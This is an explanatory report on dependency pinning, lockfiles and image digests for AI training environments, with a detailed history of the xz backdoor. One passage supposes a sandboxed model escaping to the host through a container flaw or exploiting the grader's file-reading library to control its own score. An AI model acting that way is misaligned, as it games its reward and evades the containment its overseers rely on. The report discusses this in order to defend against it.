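Lockfiles are common in open-source projects, but their use varies widely by language. Gamage and colleagues found that 81.4% of 4,859 active GitHub projects using one of seven package managers had a lockfile in their repository by March 2025. The share was 99.7% for Go and 0.9% for Gradle. It was 83.8% for Poetry, but that figure is based on only 314 projects, and the study left out Python projects that use pip alone. Many of the Python repositories used to build training environments therefore probably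 lack a lockfile.

### Vendored copies and image digests

Vendoring removes the download. The builders copy the code of cattrs, attrs and numpy into their own repository and build from those copies, so the build works without a network and later changes on PyPI cannot affect it. If somebody alters the copied code, the change appears in the repository's history, where a reviewer can read it line by line.

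Vendoring works well for cattrs and attrs, which are ordinary Python code. Much of numpy is compiled, so the builders must either copy a wheel that no reviewer can read or copy the source and compile it themselves, which adds the compiler as another dependency. Gamage and colleagues mention a Google project that uses Go's built-in vendor folder and has no hash file for its main module. They note that hashes would still be useful wherever the local copy might not be trustworthy.

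A private mirror offers similar protection only if it keeps each file unchanged and adds new versions by decision.

A container image includes more software than a list of Python packages can cover. An image can be named by a tag, such as `python:3.12`, but the publisher can move that tag to a new image at any time. A digest is a hash that identifies one exact image. It is computed from a list of the hashes of the image's layers, so changing any byte in any layer changes the digest. If a training program starts its sandboxes by digest, every rollout gets the same Debian packages, compiler, Python, cattrs, attrs, numpy and pytest.

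A digest on the Dockerfile's first line pins only the base image. Later steps still download whatever Debian and PyPI offer on the day of the build, so two builds from the same Dockerfile can give different results. To pin everything, the builders have to store the finished image and refer to it by its own digest.

### What these mechanisms leave open

A hash check only confirms that a file is the same one recorded earlier, so it can't detect a file that was already malicious then. If builders create their lockfile while a malicious release of attrs is on PyPI, the lockfile stores the malicious file's hash, and every later check succeeds. Once PyPI deletes the file, a fresh build from the lockfile fails, which at least alerts somebody, but a vendored copy or a finished image keeps working with the malicious code inside.

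The usual way of making a lock has this weakness. pip's documentation recommends the hash option as a convenient way to start a list of hashes, because it displays the hashes of the files it has just fetched. All later builds are then checked against whatever the registry served at that moment. `pylock.toml` has an optional field for each file's upload time, which helps a little. The sample file was locked on 6 March 2025, when its newest entry, a numpy wheel, had been public for 21 days. A reviewer can see from those dates that none of the files was new. Package managers later introduced cooldowns based on the same idea.

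Two programs can also read the same archive differently, so a security scanner might inspect one set of files while the installer unpacks another. A hash cannot detect this, since both programs receive an identical archive. PyPI has tightened its upload checks to counter these "parser differentials".

Using a lockfile also requires trusting everyone who can edit it. Cannon warns that someone could alter an unaudited lockfile to point to a malicious version, and suggests signing the file. Careful review would also help, but Gamage and colleagues criticise npm's lockfiles for copying in licence and funding details, which makes them long and tiring to review. A typical JavaScript repository has hundreds of packages, so a single changed address and hash would be easy to miss.

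#### Code outside the lock

A standard Python lockfile can pin the exact contents of a source package without pinning the versions of the build tools pip needs to install it. An early version of Cannon's proposal would have locked those tools, but Cannon removed that part because it confused many readers and raised many awkward cases. pip's `--only-binary :all:` option avoids the problem by refusing source packages. That works for the sample list, since all three packages have wheels, but an environment built around an obscure repository may depend on packages that exist only as source.

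Unchecked dependencies can also enter through the project under repair. The model has to edit the date-parser library, so the Dockerfile installs it from its source folder. The pip documentation advises against using the old `python setup.py install` command for this, because it downloads any missing dependency without checking its hash. The recommended command, `pip install --no-deps`, installs only the project, so all other packages must come from the hashed list.

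System packages are a larger omission from Python lockfiles, which do not cover the compression library, the C compiler or anything else the Dockerfile fetches from Debian. Only a digest of the finished image fixes those versions, but it does not cover anything downloaded after the image is built. If the grader downloads pytest when it runs, as in Harbor's sample script, either that command needs its own version pin and hashes, or pytest must already be in the image.

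#### The pnpm advisory

A lockfile tool can also omit a hash by mistake. pnpm, an alternative to npm for JavaScript, had this fault in every version before 10.26.0. OSV's *GHSA-7vhp-vf5g-r2fw* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, rates the severity as high (7.5 out of 10). pnpm's lockfile included hashes for packages from the npm registry, but when a package named a web address or a Git repository as the source of a dependency, pnpm recorded only the address.

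An attacker could publish an ordinary-looking package on npm with a dependency hosted on a server they control, and that server could deliver different code at each installation. It could send harmless code to a security reviewer and malicious code to a company's build machines, choosing by network address or time of day. Even if the victim had committed a lockfile and followed every recommendation, pnpm would report no mismatch because it had nothing to compare the download with.

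Gamage and colleagues had examined pnpm 10.1.0, one of the affected versions, and listed it among the managers that record hashes, which was correct for registry packages. The fault affected a rarer kind of dependency that a comparison of typical lockfiles would not show. A simple precaution is to search the lockfile for entries without a hash and fail the build if there are any. uv's strict option and pip's hash-checking mode do much the same.

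### The case that pinning is futile

*Pinning Is Futile* (He et al.), the best-known quantitative study of version pins, appears to argue against them. It examines what would happen if npm projects pinned all their direct dependencies. The sample consisted of 10,000 packages drawn at random from 41,516 popular ones, plus 10,000 GitHub repositories that use npm. The study compared each project's real dependency list with a copy in which every direct dependency had an exact version.

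The simulation used an npm option that ignores everything published after a chosen date. It reconstructed the dependency graph that each dependency list would have produced on 12 September 2022 and at four later dates, 90 days apart. The lists did not change during the year, so the simulation represents projects whose developers do no maintenance.

To measure exposure to malicious updates, they counted the floating dependencies in the whole graph. Each one is a place where a malicious release would install itself at the next build. They fitted a regression to the counts. If *F* is the number of floating dependencies and *N* the number of packages in the graph, pinning all direct dependencies changes the expected value of ln(*F* + 1) by

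−0.519 + 0.084 × ln(*N*)

The first term is the benefit, and the second is a penalty that grows with the graph. The formula gives about 17% fewer floating dependencies for a graph of 50 packages and about 13% more for one of 2,000. He and colleagues calculate that the two terms cancel at 498 packages (the rounded coefficients above give about 480). Of the GitHub repositories, 26% had larger graphs.

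#### Why a pin can add floating dependencies

Pins on direct dependencies achieve little because most packages in a graph are transitive, and their publishers decide which versions they accept. The increase in large graphs comes from npm's way of handling shared dependencies. When two packages need the same third package, npm looks for one version that suits both and, if there is none, installs two versions side by side.

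Suppose a project uses a text library and a web framework that itself needs version 1.4 or later of that library. If the project accepts any 1.x version, npm installs the latest one and both share it. If the project pins the library to 1.2, npm has to install 1.2 for the project and a newer version for the framework. Each copy brings its own dependencies, many of them unpinned, so the pin has increased the number of packages an attacker could target.

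The evidence that pinning is useless is stronger than the evidence that it does harm. Across all projects and dates, the average was 432 floating dependencies without pins and 428 with them. A modest harm appears only in the regression, for large graphs. The count also gives every floating dependency equal weight. He et al. assume that attackers choose packages at random, since earlier research had found no clear pattern in their targets. But a project that pins the one package an attacker later takes over benefits a great deal, even if its total does not fall.

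The harmful effect should not carry over to Python. Most package managers, including pip, install only one version of each package, so a version conflict causes an error rather than duplicate installs. He et al. expect that in such ecosystems, pinning direct dependencies would reduce exposure slightly and not increase it. The reduction is small because indirect dependencies can still float, as attrs did in the sample list after the builders pinned cattrs and numpy.

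#### Coordinated pinning

He and colleagues also simulated a collective defence on a network of all 1.57 million npm packages that had dependency data, with 7.9 million links between them. When every package used floating versions, compromising one of the 1,000 packages with the greatest reach affected an average of 1.93% of all npm downloads.

In the next scenario, a small number of maintainers pin their dependencies, review each update and catch every malicious one. The best maintainers to choose were those whose packages are both popular and on many of the paths between other packages. When 100 of them pinned their direct dependencies, the average damage fell by 30%, to about 1.35% of downloads. When they could pass their entire locked dependency graph on to their users, the damage fell by 76% from its original level, to a little under 0.5%.

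The second version requires a change to npm, which currently ignores the lockfiles of packages installed as dependencies. Both results also depend on the generous assumptions that reviewers work instantly and never miss anything, and that the malicious version stays available long enough for the rest of the ecosystem to install it. He and colleagues present the simulation as a first exploration, and add that the debate about version ranges matters less if registries remove malicious releases quickly.

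#### Environments that can lock everything

The study's title suggests a broader conclusion than its findings support, because the findings concern pins on direct dependencies. A training environment is a final application in the sense that nobody installs it as a component of something else, so its builders can lock every package in it, as He and colleagues recommend for applications. Only 44% of the GitHub repositories in their data had committed an npm lockfile.

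The maintainers of a date-parsing library might reasonably have no lockfile, because their users would never receive it. They publish version ranges so that the parser can coexist with other packages. An agent that builds an environment from their repository inherits those ranges and, unless told otherwise, installs the newest versions that fit. The environment's builders therefore have to create the lockfile themselves. With 45,320 environments, as in *daVinci-Env*, this has to be an automatic step that runs once the tests behave as expected and saves the exact packages used.

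The builders could use He and colleagues' method to improve lockfiles for old code. If a task comes from a bug fixed in 2023, the builders can ask the installer for packages as they stood in 2023. The resulting lock would leave out every version published since, including any malicious ones, and would be closer to what the project's developers used when the tests passed. This does not help with tasks based on last week's changes, and a malicious version from before the chosen date could still get in if the registry had never removed it.

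### The cost of frozen code

Locked code does not receive security patches. In He and colleagues' simulation, the average project had 2.13 dependencies with known vulnerabilities when its versions could float and 2.70 when they were pinned, about a quarter more. Pinning also raised the number of outdated direct dependencies from 5.96 to 8.78. Both increases were larger in projects with larger dependency graphs. The simulation was a worst case in that nobody updated anything for a year, but it pinned only direct dependencies. A full lock that nobody maintains would freeze the transitive packages as well.

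This is a serious objection for ordinary software, because known vulnerabilities are public and criminals look for systems that still have them. Malicious releases are rarer, and registries can remove them. The makers of update tools try to allow for both risks. GitHub's automatic updater, Dependabot, now waits three days before it proposes an ordinary new version, but SecurityWeek reports that security fixes are exempt from the delay.

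Missing security updates matters less inside a sandbox, because the model can already run any command it likes in its own container. Exploiting a known flaw in the date parser's copy of numpy would usually give it no new abilities. Updates also pose a particular problem here, because a new version of a dependency can change which tests fail before the repair and pass after it. An unnoticed change in pytest could alter rewards halfway through a training run.

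Outside the sandbox, the usual reasons to update apply in full. A flaw in the container software might let a model's commands escape to the host. If the grader opens files the model wrote, a flaw in the library that reads them could let the model control its own score. The training program runs beside the access keys and the model's weights. Builders have good reason to freeze a task's contents for as long as they use it, but to update these surrounding components promptly, with a new lock each time.

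Each time builders regenerate a lockfile, they accept whatever the registry offers that day, just as they did the first time. They could review the changes as a safeguard, but reviewing 848 JavaScript packages is far less manageable than reviewing three Python packages. Most reviewers would look at the version numbers, perhaps read the changelog, and check that the release came from the project's usual maintainers.

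## How the xz backdoor was built and found, 2021–2024

Someone using the name Jia Tan joined the project behind xz, a widely used compression package, as a volunteer in 2021 and became one of its two maintainers. After preparing five releases that contained nothing malicious, Jia Tan published version 5.6.0 on 24 February 2024, which contained a backdoor, a concealed way into other people's computers. The attacker did not need a look-alike package name or a stolen password, and a reviewer who checked only that the release came from its usual maintainers would have approved it.

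### Why a login server loaded a compression library

The xz package consists mainly of the command xz, which compresses and unpacks files, and the library liblzma, which lets other programs do the same (Dubex, 2024). Lasse Collin, a Finnish developer, designed the file format with some help between 2005 and 2008. Its files are about 30% smaller than older gzip files, and Linux distributions such as Debian and Fedora adopted it for software packages and the Linux kernel. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) cites an analysis in which nearly 30,000 Debian and Ubuntu packages used xz.

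The attacker targeted OpenSSH, the software that administrators use to log in to remote machines. Its server program, sshd, waits for connections and runs with full administrator rights. OpenSSH does not use liblzma itself, but some Linux distributions modify OpenSSH before shipping it, and their changes bring the library into sshd.

Those distributions start their services with systemd, a program that tracks whether each service is ready. *Wolves in the Repository* (Przymus and Durieux, 2025) describes how the distributions patch sshd to notify systemd when it has started. The patched sshd does this through a library called libsystemd, which in early 2024 depended on the compression library liblzma. When Linux starts a program, it loads the whole chain of libraries into the program's memory, so starting sshd also loaded liblzma, whose code could then run with sshd's rights.

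Debian, Ubuntu and Fedora all patched sshd in this way, while Arch Linux, Gentoo and NixOS did not, according to the programmer Russ Cox's *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024). On the patched systems, liblzma was a transitive dependency of sshd, two steps down the dependency graph. This dependency did not appear in OpenSSH's own source code.

### How Jia Tan became a maintainer

Collin had maintained xz alone for years in his spare time. Przymus and Durieux describe the project as stagnant before 2021, with around ten active members on its chat channel, and they think this made it attractive to an attacker.

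The account's first known open-source change was made in 2021 to libarchive, a different compression library. Schneier on Security's *XZ Utils Backdoor* quotes a news report that calls the change suspicious in retrospect because it replaced a function for printing text with a less secure one, but nobody noticed at the time. On 29 October 2021, Jia Tan sent a first patch to the xz mailing list, which added a small settings file for text editors. A second patch, a month later, addressed an apparent problem with reproducible builds, which let anyone compile the same source and get an identical file. On 7 February 2022, Collin merged the first change that listed Jia Tan's email address as its author. Cox judges the early patches harmless, even with hindsight.

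#### The complaints of 2022

Other accounts began to complain about Collin. On 22 April 2022 somebody using the name Jigar Kumar objected that a patch Jia Tan had sent three days earlier was still pending, and said that patches spent years on the mailing list. Collin had by then merged four of Jia Tan's patches. On 19 May an account called Dennis Ens asked whether anyone still maintained the Java version of xz. Collin apologised for being slow and wrote that his resources were too limited. He added that Jia Tan had been helping him privately and might have a bigger role in the future.

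The messages became harsher in June, when Kumar wrote that nothing would progress without a new maintainer and that the present one had lost interest. Collin replied the next day that he had not lost interest, but that long-term mental health problems, among other things, had limited what he could do. He also reminded the list that xz was "an unpaid hobby project". On 21 June Ens wrote that he was sorry to hear this but that Collin should know his limits, and suggested that he hand over either the C version or the Java one. The following day Kumar asked why Jia Tan could not commit the changes. On 29 June Collin told the list that Jia Tan was practically a co-maintainer already.

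The evidence that Kumar and Ens were invented is circumstantial but fairly strong. Cox repeats the journalist Brian Krebs's observation that many of the email addresses appear nowhere else on the internet, not even in leaked databases. The Intercept's *The Other Players Who Helped (Almost) Make the World's Biggest Backdoor Hack* found that the encryption keys of the Proton Mail accounts dated from the day of the first message or a few days before it. Users can replace their keys, so the addresses could be older. The mailing list had 29 active users before this phase. Przymus and Durieux counted eight newcomers during the phase, six of whom never appeared outside it.

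The effect of the complaints is harder to judge. Cox thinks they worked, but Collin had already mentioned a bigger role for Jia Tan on 19 May, before the harshest messages arrived, explaining that he could not keep up with the work himself. *Free software's not-so-eXZellent adventure*, from the Linux news site LWN, points out that well-rested and well-paid maintainers also welcome capable volunteers, so a patient attacker would have a good chance in many projects.

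#### Commit rights, then release rights

Jia Tan gained control in small steps. The project moved to GitHub in late 2022, and Przymus and Durieux report that Jia Tan created the organisation account there and so owned it. On 30 November, Collin changed the address for bug reports so that they reached both him and Jia Tan. On 30 December, Jia Tan merged a batch of changes directly into the repository. This is the first proof that Jia Tan had commit rights, the permission to change the code without anyone's approval. In March 2023, Jia Tan also became the contact for OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that searches open-source programs for bugs by feeding them unusual data.

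Sources disagree about when Jia Tan could first publish a release. Cox gives 18 March 2023, the date of version 5.4.2. Collin corrects this in his review of the project's history on xz's Tukaani website. Jia Tan signed the repository tag for that version, but Collin made and signed the release tarball, the archive that distributions download. Jia Tan made the tarballs for 5.2.12 and 5.4.3 to 5.4.6. Collin later checked all five and found no malicious content.

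Before version 5.4.5 was announced, Collin noticed that the files in its tarball had the wrong ownership data. Jia Tan had most likely run the standard packaging command instead of the project's own. Jia Tan would not admit this simple mistake, although doing so would have ended the questions. Collin compared the tarball with one he had made himself, found no other difference and let the release go ahead. The same comparison would have exposed the altered file in version 5.6.0.

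Most of Jia Tan's work was genuine. *Towards Socio-Technical Topology-Aware Adaptive Threat Detection in Software Supply Chains* (2025) counts more than 500 patches across several GitHub projects, whereas Przymus and Durieux found only eight malicious commits in xz. Documentation and translations made up the largest part by volume. Collin's review resembles a maintainer's ordinary notes on a colleague's work, with sound fixes, a memory leak, some needlessly complicated code and a few arguments about style.

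### Versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1

Collin traces the first commit that prepared for the backdoor to January 2024. Jia Tan also moved the project's website to GitHub that month, gaining control of the page where users looked for new versions. Collin alone kept access to the main tukaani.org site and his own copy of the repositories.

On 23 February Jia Tan added several binary files to the test data folder, and the next day published version 5.6.0. On 26 February Debian accepted it into its unstable branch, where new versions arrive first. A day later Jia Tan began writing to Richard Jones, an employee at the Linux company Red Hat, to get the new version into Fedora 40.

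A change to systemd then threatened the plan. On 29 February a developer proposed that libsystemd stop loading liblzma automatically, which would have cut the link to sshd. The systemd project accepted the change on 5 March, but distributions would get it only with a later version. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont has speculated that news of the change made the attacker hurry. Developers had mentioned it in late January, but Przymus and Durieux date the first backdoor commit to 22 January, so the news could explain the pace of the attack better than its start.

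The other threat was a mistake in the hidden code. On 4 March users of Red Hat's distributions began to see errors in liblzma from Valgrind, a tool that detects faulty use of memory, and the errors pointed at the function through which the backdoor started. Jia Tan responded with a series of changes:

- On 5 March, Jia Tan fixed two real bugs in nearby code.
- On 8 March, Jia Tan committed a supposed fix for the Valgrind errors, which Cox considers a diversion.
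- On 9 March, Jia Tan replaced the two test files that contained the hidden code, and this removed the cause of the errors. The accompanying note claimed that the old files had come from random data and that the new ones would be easier to reproduce.

Jia Tan released version 5.6.1 on the same day. Cox's second article, *The xz attack shell script* (2024), describes an addition in this version that made the build also search the test folder for further hidden scripts. The attacker could then deliver a later update in a new test file, without the excuse that replacing existing files had required, and evidently expected to maintain the backdoor for some time.

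Efforts to persuade distributors continued until the backdoor was found. On 25 March an account named Hans Jansen, which had last contributed to xz nine months earlier, asked Debian to move to 5.6.1, and several unknown accounts supported the request. Debian updated its package two days later. On 28 March Jia Tan asked Ubuntu to do the same.

Jia Tan also sabotaged xz's use of Landlock, a Linux feature that lets a program restrict its own access to files. The build compiles a small test program to check whether the system supports Landlock. In February, Jia Tan added a stray full stop to that program, so the test always failed and xz went without the protection. This affected the xz command but not liblzma, so it did not help the attack on sshd. Cox suspects that it was preparation for something else, but nobody knows what.

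### The trigger in the tarball and the payload in the test files

xz, like many older Unix programs, uses a set of tools called Autotools to work out how to compile itself on each machine. The maintainer runs these tools once and packs their output into the release tarball, so that users do not need to install them. The repository leaves the generated files out. A tarball therefore normally contains files that the repository lacks, and few people read them.

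Jia Tan hid the trigger in one of these files, a standard support file that many projects copy from a shared collection of build code. The copy in the xz tarballs had a higher version number, a newer copyright year and a few obscure extra lines. Cox calls the changes fairly plausible at a glance. The altered file was never in the repository, so the archives that GitHub generates automatically did not contain it either.

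The backdoor's payload, its malicious code, was scrambled and hidden in two test files in the public repository. One file passed for a corrupt archive and the other for a large valid one. They fitted in because a compression library needs many strange and damaged files to test whether it can handle them. A notice in the test folder, written before Jia Tan became involved, stated that many of the files were made by hand and had no readable source. The developer who discovered the backdoor reported that no test in 5.6.0 used the two files, but Collin notes that the test program tries to unpack every file in the folder, so in a limited sense they did serve as tests.

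When a distribution built its xz package from the tarball, the two halves came together:

1. The build started with its usual set-up stage, which ran the extra lines in the altered support file.
2. Those lines found the supposedly corrupt archive, reversed a simple scrambling and recovered a short script.
3. The short script extracted a longer one from the other test file. This longer script checked whether it was running in the kind of build that the attacker wanted.
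4. If so, it changed the instructions for compiling liblzma, and the compiler's output ended up with a ready-made piece of machine code inside it.

The resulting library compressed files normally, but it also contained machine code that appeared in no readable source file, so reading all of xz's program code would not have revealed it. The test files are inert without the trigger. Collin left them in the repository's history because removing them would mainly have stopped antivirus warnings.

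Tukaani's *xz backdoor* (2024), Collin's page of facts about the case, confirms that Jia Tan created and signed the tarballs of both versions. A distribution that verified a tarball's signature, or compared the file with a recorded hash, would have correctly concluded that the tarball was the maintainer's own release.

### Conditions for activation

Only certain builds of the library contained the backdoor, and it became active only under certain circumstances. Andres Freund, who discovered it, listed most of the conditions for both in his report.

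| Stage | Condition | People who would have noticed nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Build | Linux on an x86-64 processor, the usual kind in PCs and servers | Anyone building for other processors, such as ARM |
| Build | The GCC compiler and the GNU linker | Anyone using other compilers, such as Clang |
| Build | A Debian or RPM package build (RPM is the package format of Fedora and Red Hat) | Anyone compiling the tarball by hand |
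| Running | The program has the usual path of sshd | Users of most other programs that load liblzma |
| Running | No terminal type set | Anyone starting sshd from a command line |
| Running | A language setting present | Anyone starting sshd with no settings at all |
| Running | No linker diagnostics and no recognised debugger | Many people who were examining the program |

Freund thought the package condition was there to frustrate investigators. Someone who suspected xz and compiled the 5.6.0 tarball on a laptop would have obtained a clean library and might have stopped looking. Starting sshd from a terminal, the most obvious way to test the infected library, also left the backdoor dormant, because terminals set a terminal type. The service manager does not set one, so the backdoor was active in normal operation. Freund was less certain about the condition on the program's path, and he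 thought other servers that load libsystemd might also have been affected.

### How the code took over sshd

liblzma calculates checksums to detect damaged data, and the fastest way to do this depends on the processor. On 22 June 2023 Hans Jansen submitted patches that used a Linux feature called indirect functions, or ifunc. With ifunc, a library includes several versions of a function and a small piece of code, the resolver, that selects one when the program starts. Collin reworked the patches and Jia Tan merged them. As a speed improvement they were respectable. They also gave the attacker a place where code from liblzma would run very early in the life of sshd.

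A program keeps a table with the memory addresses of the library functions it calls. Linux fills in this table at start-up and can then make it read-only, so that an attacker who breaks in later can't redirect the calls. The hidden code replaced part of liblzma's resolvers, which run before the table becomes read-only, and used this interval to install a hook in the dynamic linker, the part of the system that fills in the addresses. When the linker reached the function that checks RSA cryptographic signatures, the backdoor substituted the address of its own function.

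To do this, the backdoor first had to search the lists of function names in memory. This search was slow and ran each time sshd started.

On 7 July 2023, two weeks after Hans Jansen's patches, Jia Tan disabled ifunc in the builds that OSS-Fuzz tested, saying it conflicted with a memory-checking tool. Cox accepts that this may have been innocent. Przymus and Durieux leave open whether the patches were a genuine contribution, but they note that Jansen's GitHub account was created after 2021, was used for little else and became inactive after the backdoor was discovered. Jansen's request to Debian in March 2024 makes an innocent explanation harder to believe.

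### What the private key allowed

A user can log in over SSH with a pair of keys instead of a password. The private key stays on the user's computer and produces signatures, which the server checks with the matching public key. The user's computer sends this public key to the server during login. An RSA public key contains a very large number that the sender can choose freely.

The attacker used that number as an envelope. The substituted function examined it for a hidden message that only the owner of one particular private key could have produced. If it found none, it passed the request to the genuine RSA function and the login continued as usual. If it found one, then according to Przymus and Durieux the attacker could do either of two things:

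- run commands of their choice on the server, before it had asked who they were;
- log in with any password at all.

*On the critical path to implant backdoors* (Lins, Mayrhofer et al., 2024) reports that the backdoor let an attacker run commands remotely without first authenticating. The attacker needed no account on the machine, and the commands would have run with sshd's administrator rights.

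The design also prevented anyone without the attacker's private key from using the backdoor. The infected library needed only the matching public key to recognise the attacker's messages, so researchers who took it apart could learn how it worked, but neither they nor a rival could use it. Defenders could not find infected servers by sending trial messages either, because an infected server would have responded to messages made without the private key as a healthy one would.

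Nobody outside the attack has seen a command sent through the backdoor, so its purpose is unknown. Schneier on Security mentions stealing encryption keys and installing malware as possibilities.

### Freund's half second

Andres Freund is a Microsoft engineer who works on the PostgreSQL database. The Intercept reports that he was trying to improve the performance of his computer, which ran Debian's unstable branch, when a program's processor use made him suspicious. He had also seen Valgrind errors in liblzma over the previous weeks.

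Freund (2024) reported the slowdown in a message to a public security mailing list, *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*. When he tried to log in to his own machine as a nonexistent user, sshd refused him after 0.299 seconds with the earlier library and 0.807 seconds with the infected one. Even failed logins were slow because the backdoor ran its setup before sshd had considered the request.

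When Freund first started the server by hand, the delay disappeared, as the attacker had presumably intended. He then worked out which settings mattered and found that he could reproduce the delay without a login or even a running server. Displaying sshd's help text took about half a second on an older machine of his, but about a hundredth of a second if he also set a terminal type, which should not affect the help text. He recorded the path the processor took in the slow and fast cases, which differed only in that setting, and looked for the point where the paths diverged.

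Andres Freund initially blamed Debian's packaging, but then traced the problem to the tarballs that the xz project had published. On 28 March he privately informed Debian's security team and then a closed mailing list of Linux distributors. He did not tell the xz project, because one of its maintainers appeared to be involved. He reported the backdoor publicly on Friday 29 March, 34 days after the release of 5.6.0. Red Hat registered the flaw as CVE-2024-3094, which received the maximum severity score of 10.

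Freund wrote in his report that he was not a security researcher, had not analysed everything, and had not yet worked out what the code checked for. Because the code ran before the login decision, he inferred that it probably gave some form of access. He also considered whether somebody had broken into Jia Tan's computer, but thought this less likely because Jia Tan had discussed the supposed fixes on several mailing lists over several weeks.

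LWN reported that some people credited the community's habits of testing and curiosity with defeating a sophisticated attack, while others saw a disaster that only luck had prevented. In LWN's view, both were right. The luck was that the backdoor had a memory bug and a slow search, and that it reached Freund, who measured login times. But he could trace the delay to its cause because the source code, tarballs and history of every package involved were public.

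### How far the two versions had spread

Most of the distributions that had taken in the new versions had put them only into branches for testing and development.

| Distribution | Version it contained | Did its sshd load liblzma? |
|---|---|---|
| Debian unstable | 5.6.0 from 26 February, 5.6.1 from 27 March | Yes |
| Debian testing | 5.6.0 from 5 March | Yes |
| Fedora Rawhide and the Fedora 40 beta | A backdoored version | Yes |
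| Ubuntu 24.04, still in development | A backdoored version | Yes |
| openSUSE Tumbleweed | A backdoored version | Yes |
| Arch Linux | 5.6.1 | No |
| Gentoo | 5.6.0 | No |

Tumbleweed is the exception among the affected systems because it is a rolling distribution, updated continuously and used every day. No stable release of Debian or Ubuntu contained the backdoor. Przymus and Durieux believe that the attacker timed the campaign for Red Hat Enterprise Linux 9.4, which came out on 30 April. The requests on record concern Fedora 40, Debian and Ubuntu, so the aim may have been broader.

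Debian returned to the older xz code on 28 March, under a version number that began with 5.6.1 so that computers would accept it as an upgrade. Two days later it stopped building packages while it reinstalled its build machines from the stable release, apparently in case the malicious code had escaped from the isolated environments where packages are compiled. Ubuntu postponed the beta of its next release by a week and rebuilt all its packages.

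A training environment could have picked up the backdoored library if its image took system packages from Debian's testing branch between 5 and 28 March 2024. Sandboxes rarely run an SSH server, so the code would probably have stayed dormant there. The risk would have been greater on machines outside the sandbox that engineers log in to over SSH.

Collin had to check nearly three years of work by his co-maintainer, Jia Tan. GitHub suspended both their accounts, restored Collin's on 2 April and reopened the repositories a week later. On 29 May he published the finished review of the commits and version 5.6.2, which contained neither the backdoor nor ifunc. Przymus and Durieux report that the project is now more active than before Jia Tan arrived, and that a long-standing contributor from Gentoo has become its second main maintainer.

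### Who was behind Jia Tan

FOSS Force's *The XZ Backdoor Long Con Chronicled in 'Half a Second'* noted in July 2026 that Jia Tan's identity had not been publicly established and that no reports had confirmed widespread exploitation of the backdoor.

It is also unclear whether the name belonged to one person or several. The supporting accounts, the lobbying of distributors and the range of skills involved suggest a group. xz's own list of authors, reproduced in a FreeBSD code review, attributes the backdoor to Jia Tan and "the team behind him", but offers no evidence about that team. LWN considers government backing a reasonable guess given the time and resources the attack took, but calls it speculation. The security researcher Dave Aitel thought the pattern fitted APT29, a group that Western analysts connect with Russian foreign intelligence. Molly, a system administrator at the digital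 rights organisation Electronic Frontier Foundation, told The Intercept that nothing yet indicated whether a state, a criminal group or a lone developer was responsible.

Several clues have turned out to be weaker than they first looked. Some analysts tried to work out where Jia Tan lived from the time zones recorded in the commits. Collin attributes the inconsistencies to the two maintainers sometimes committing work in each other's names by agreement, and to routine Git commands that can rewrite the recorded dates. Jia Tan had put one commit that people found suspicious in Collin's name because Collin had written much of it. LWN also interpreted a change to the project's security policy as an attempt to contain vulnerability reports. Collin says he had already asked Jia Tan to simplify similar documents and found the change reasonable, although he would have preferred a disclosure deadline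 shorter than the 90 days Jia Tan wanted to keep.

There is no public evidence that the same source put a backdoor in a second project. LWN doubts that an attacker this patient relied on a single package, and expects that other identities are at work elsewhere.

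## What the xz backdoor showed about those defences, 2024–2025

Version pins, hashes and lockfiles guard against changes made after somebody has approved a version, so they depend on the maintainer who releases it being honest. They could not detect the backdoor in xz 5.6.0 and 5.6.1 because whoever was behind Jia Tan was a legitimate maintainer and added it before releasing those versions. A builder who recorded the hash of 5.6.1 on the day it came out recorded the hash of a malicious file.

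### Each defence against versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1

Julien Malka, who works on the Linux distribution NixOS, rebuilt the backdoored package and described the results in *How NixOS and reproducible builds could have detected the xz backdoor* (2025). The Debian developer Otto Kekäläinen audited Debian's xz packages in *Could the XZ backdoor have been detected* (Optimized by Otto). The table combines their findings with the dates on record. "Stated" means a source reported or tested the fact, and "inferred" means the result follows from how the backdoor worked.

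| Defence | Would it have kept the backdoor out? | Reason | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pin to an earlier version, such as 5.4.5 | Yes | The earlier tarballs were clean | Stated by Collin after his review |
| Lockfile with the hash of 5.6.1 | No | The download matches the hash of the malicious file | Malka shows this for 5.6.0, and 5.6.1 is inferred |
| Vendored copy of the tarball | No | The copy includes the payload and the trigger | Inferred |
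| Vendored copy of the repository | Yes, for these two versions | The payload is there, but the trigger is missing | Stated by Tukaani |
| Maintainer's signature | No | Jia Tan signed both tarballs | Stated by Tukaani |
| Reproducible build, both times from the tarball | No | Both builds produce the same infected library | Inferred |
| Reproducible build, once from the tarball and once from the repository | Only if the build resembled Debian or Red Hat packaging | Elsewhere the trigger did nothing, so the two results matched | Tested by Malka |
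| Comparison of tarball with repository | Possibly | The altered file appears among many harmless extra files | The difference is stated, and the chance of noticing it is inferred |
| Code review of the repository | Unlikely | The trigger was absent, and the payload looked like test data | Inferred from the published analyses |
| Waiting before installing a release | Only with a wait of more than 34 days | Disclosure came 34 days after 5.6.0 and 20 days after 5.6.1 | Dates stated, effect inferred |

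Pinning to an earlier version looks like the best defence, but partly with hindsight. Jia Tan had also made the 5.4.5 tarball, and nobody could be sure it was clean until Collin had checked it. Pins also have to be updated eventually. A team that took xz straight from the project and renewed its lock once a year, on a random day, would have had about a one in eleven chance of doing so in the 34 days between the first backdoored release and its disclosure, while a team that renewed it every month would certainly have done so.

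### Correct hashes and valid signatures

NixOS distributed the malicious xz 5.6.0 to its users despite checking the download's hash. Its recipe for each package records the hash of the source file, and the recipe for xz 5.6.0 held the hash of Jia Tan's tarball, so the download matched. The backdoor was inactive on NixOS because it targeted other distributions.

Malka was surprised that NixOS had used the tarball, because its developers usually build from the archives that GitHub generates from a repository. NixOS makes an exception for xz, which it needs to unpack the source code of several of the basic tools it compiles before everything else. Building xz from its repository requires Autoconf, which depends on xz. The tarball already contains Autoconf's output, so using it avoids this circular dependency. The packages that a system builds first can therefore be the hardest to build from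 the most trustworthy source.

The signature was genuine, as was the hash. Björn Persson pointed out on a Fedora mailing list that Fedora's xz package had included Jia Tan's public key since 4 May 2023, so Fedora's packagers had accepted the key almost ten months before the attack. Persson thought the attacker might have prepared for a long time or stolen an honest developer's key, and the signature could not show which. Kekäläinen explains that a valid signature proves only that somebody with a particular key signed the content.

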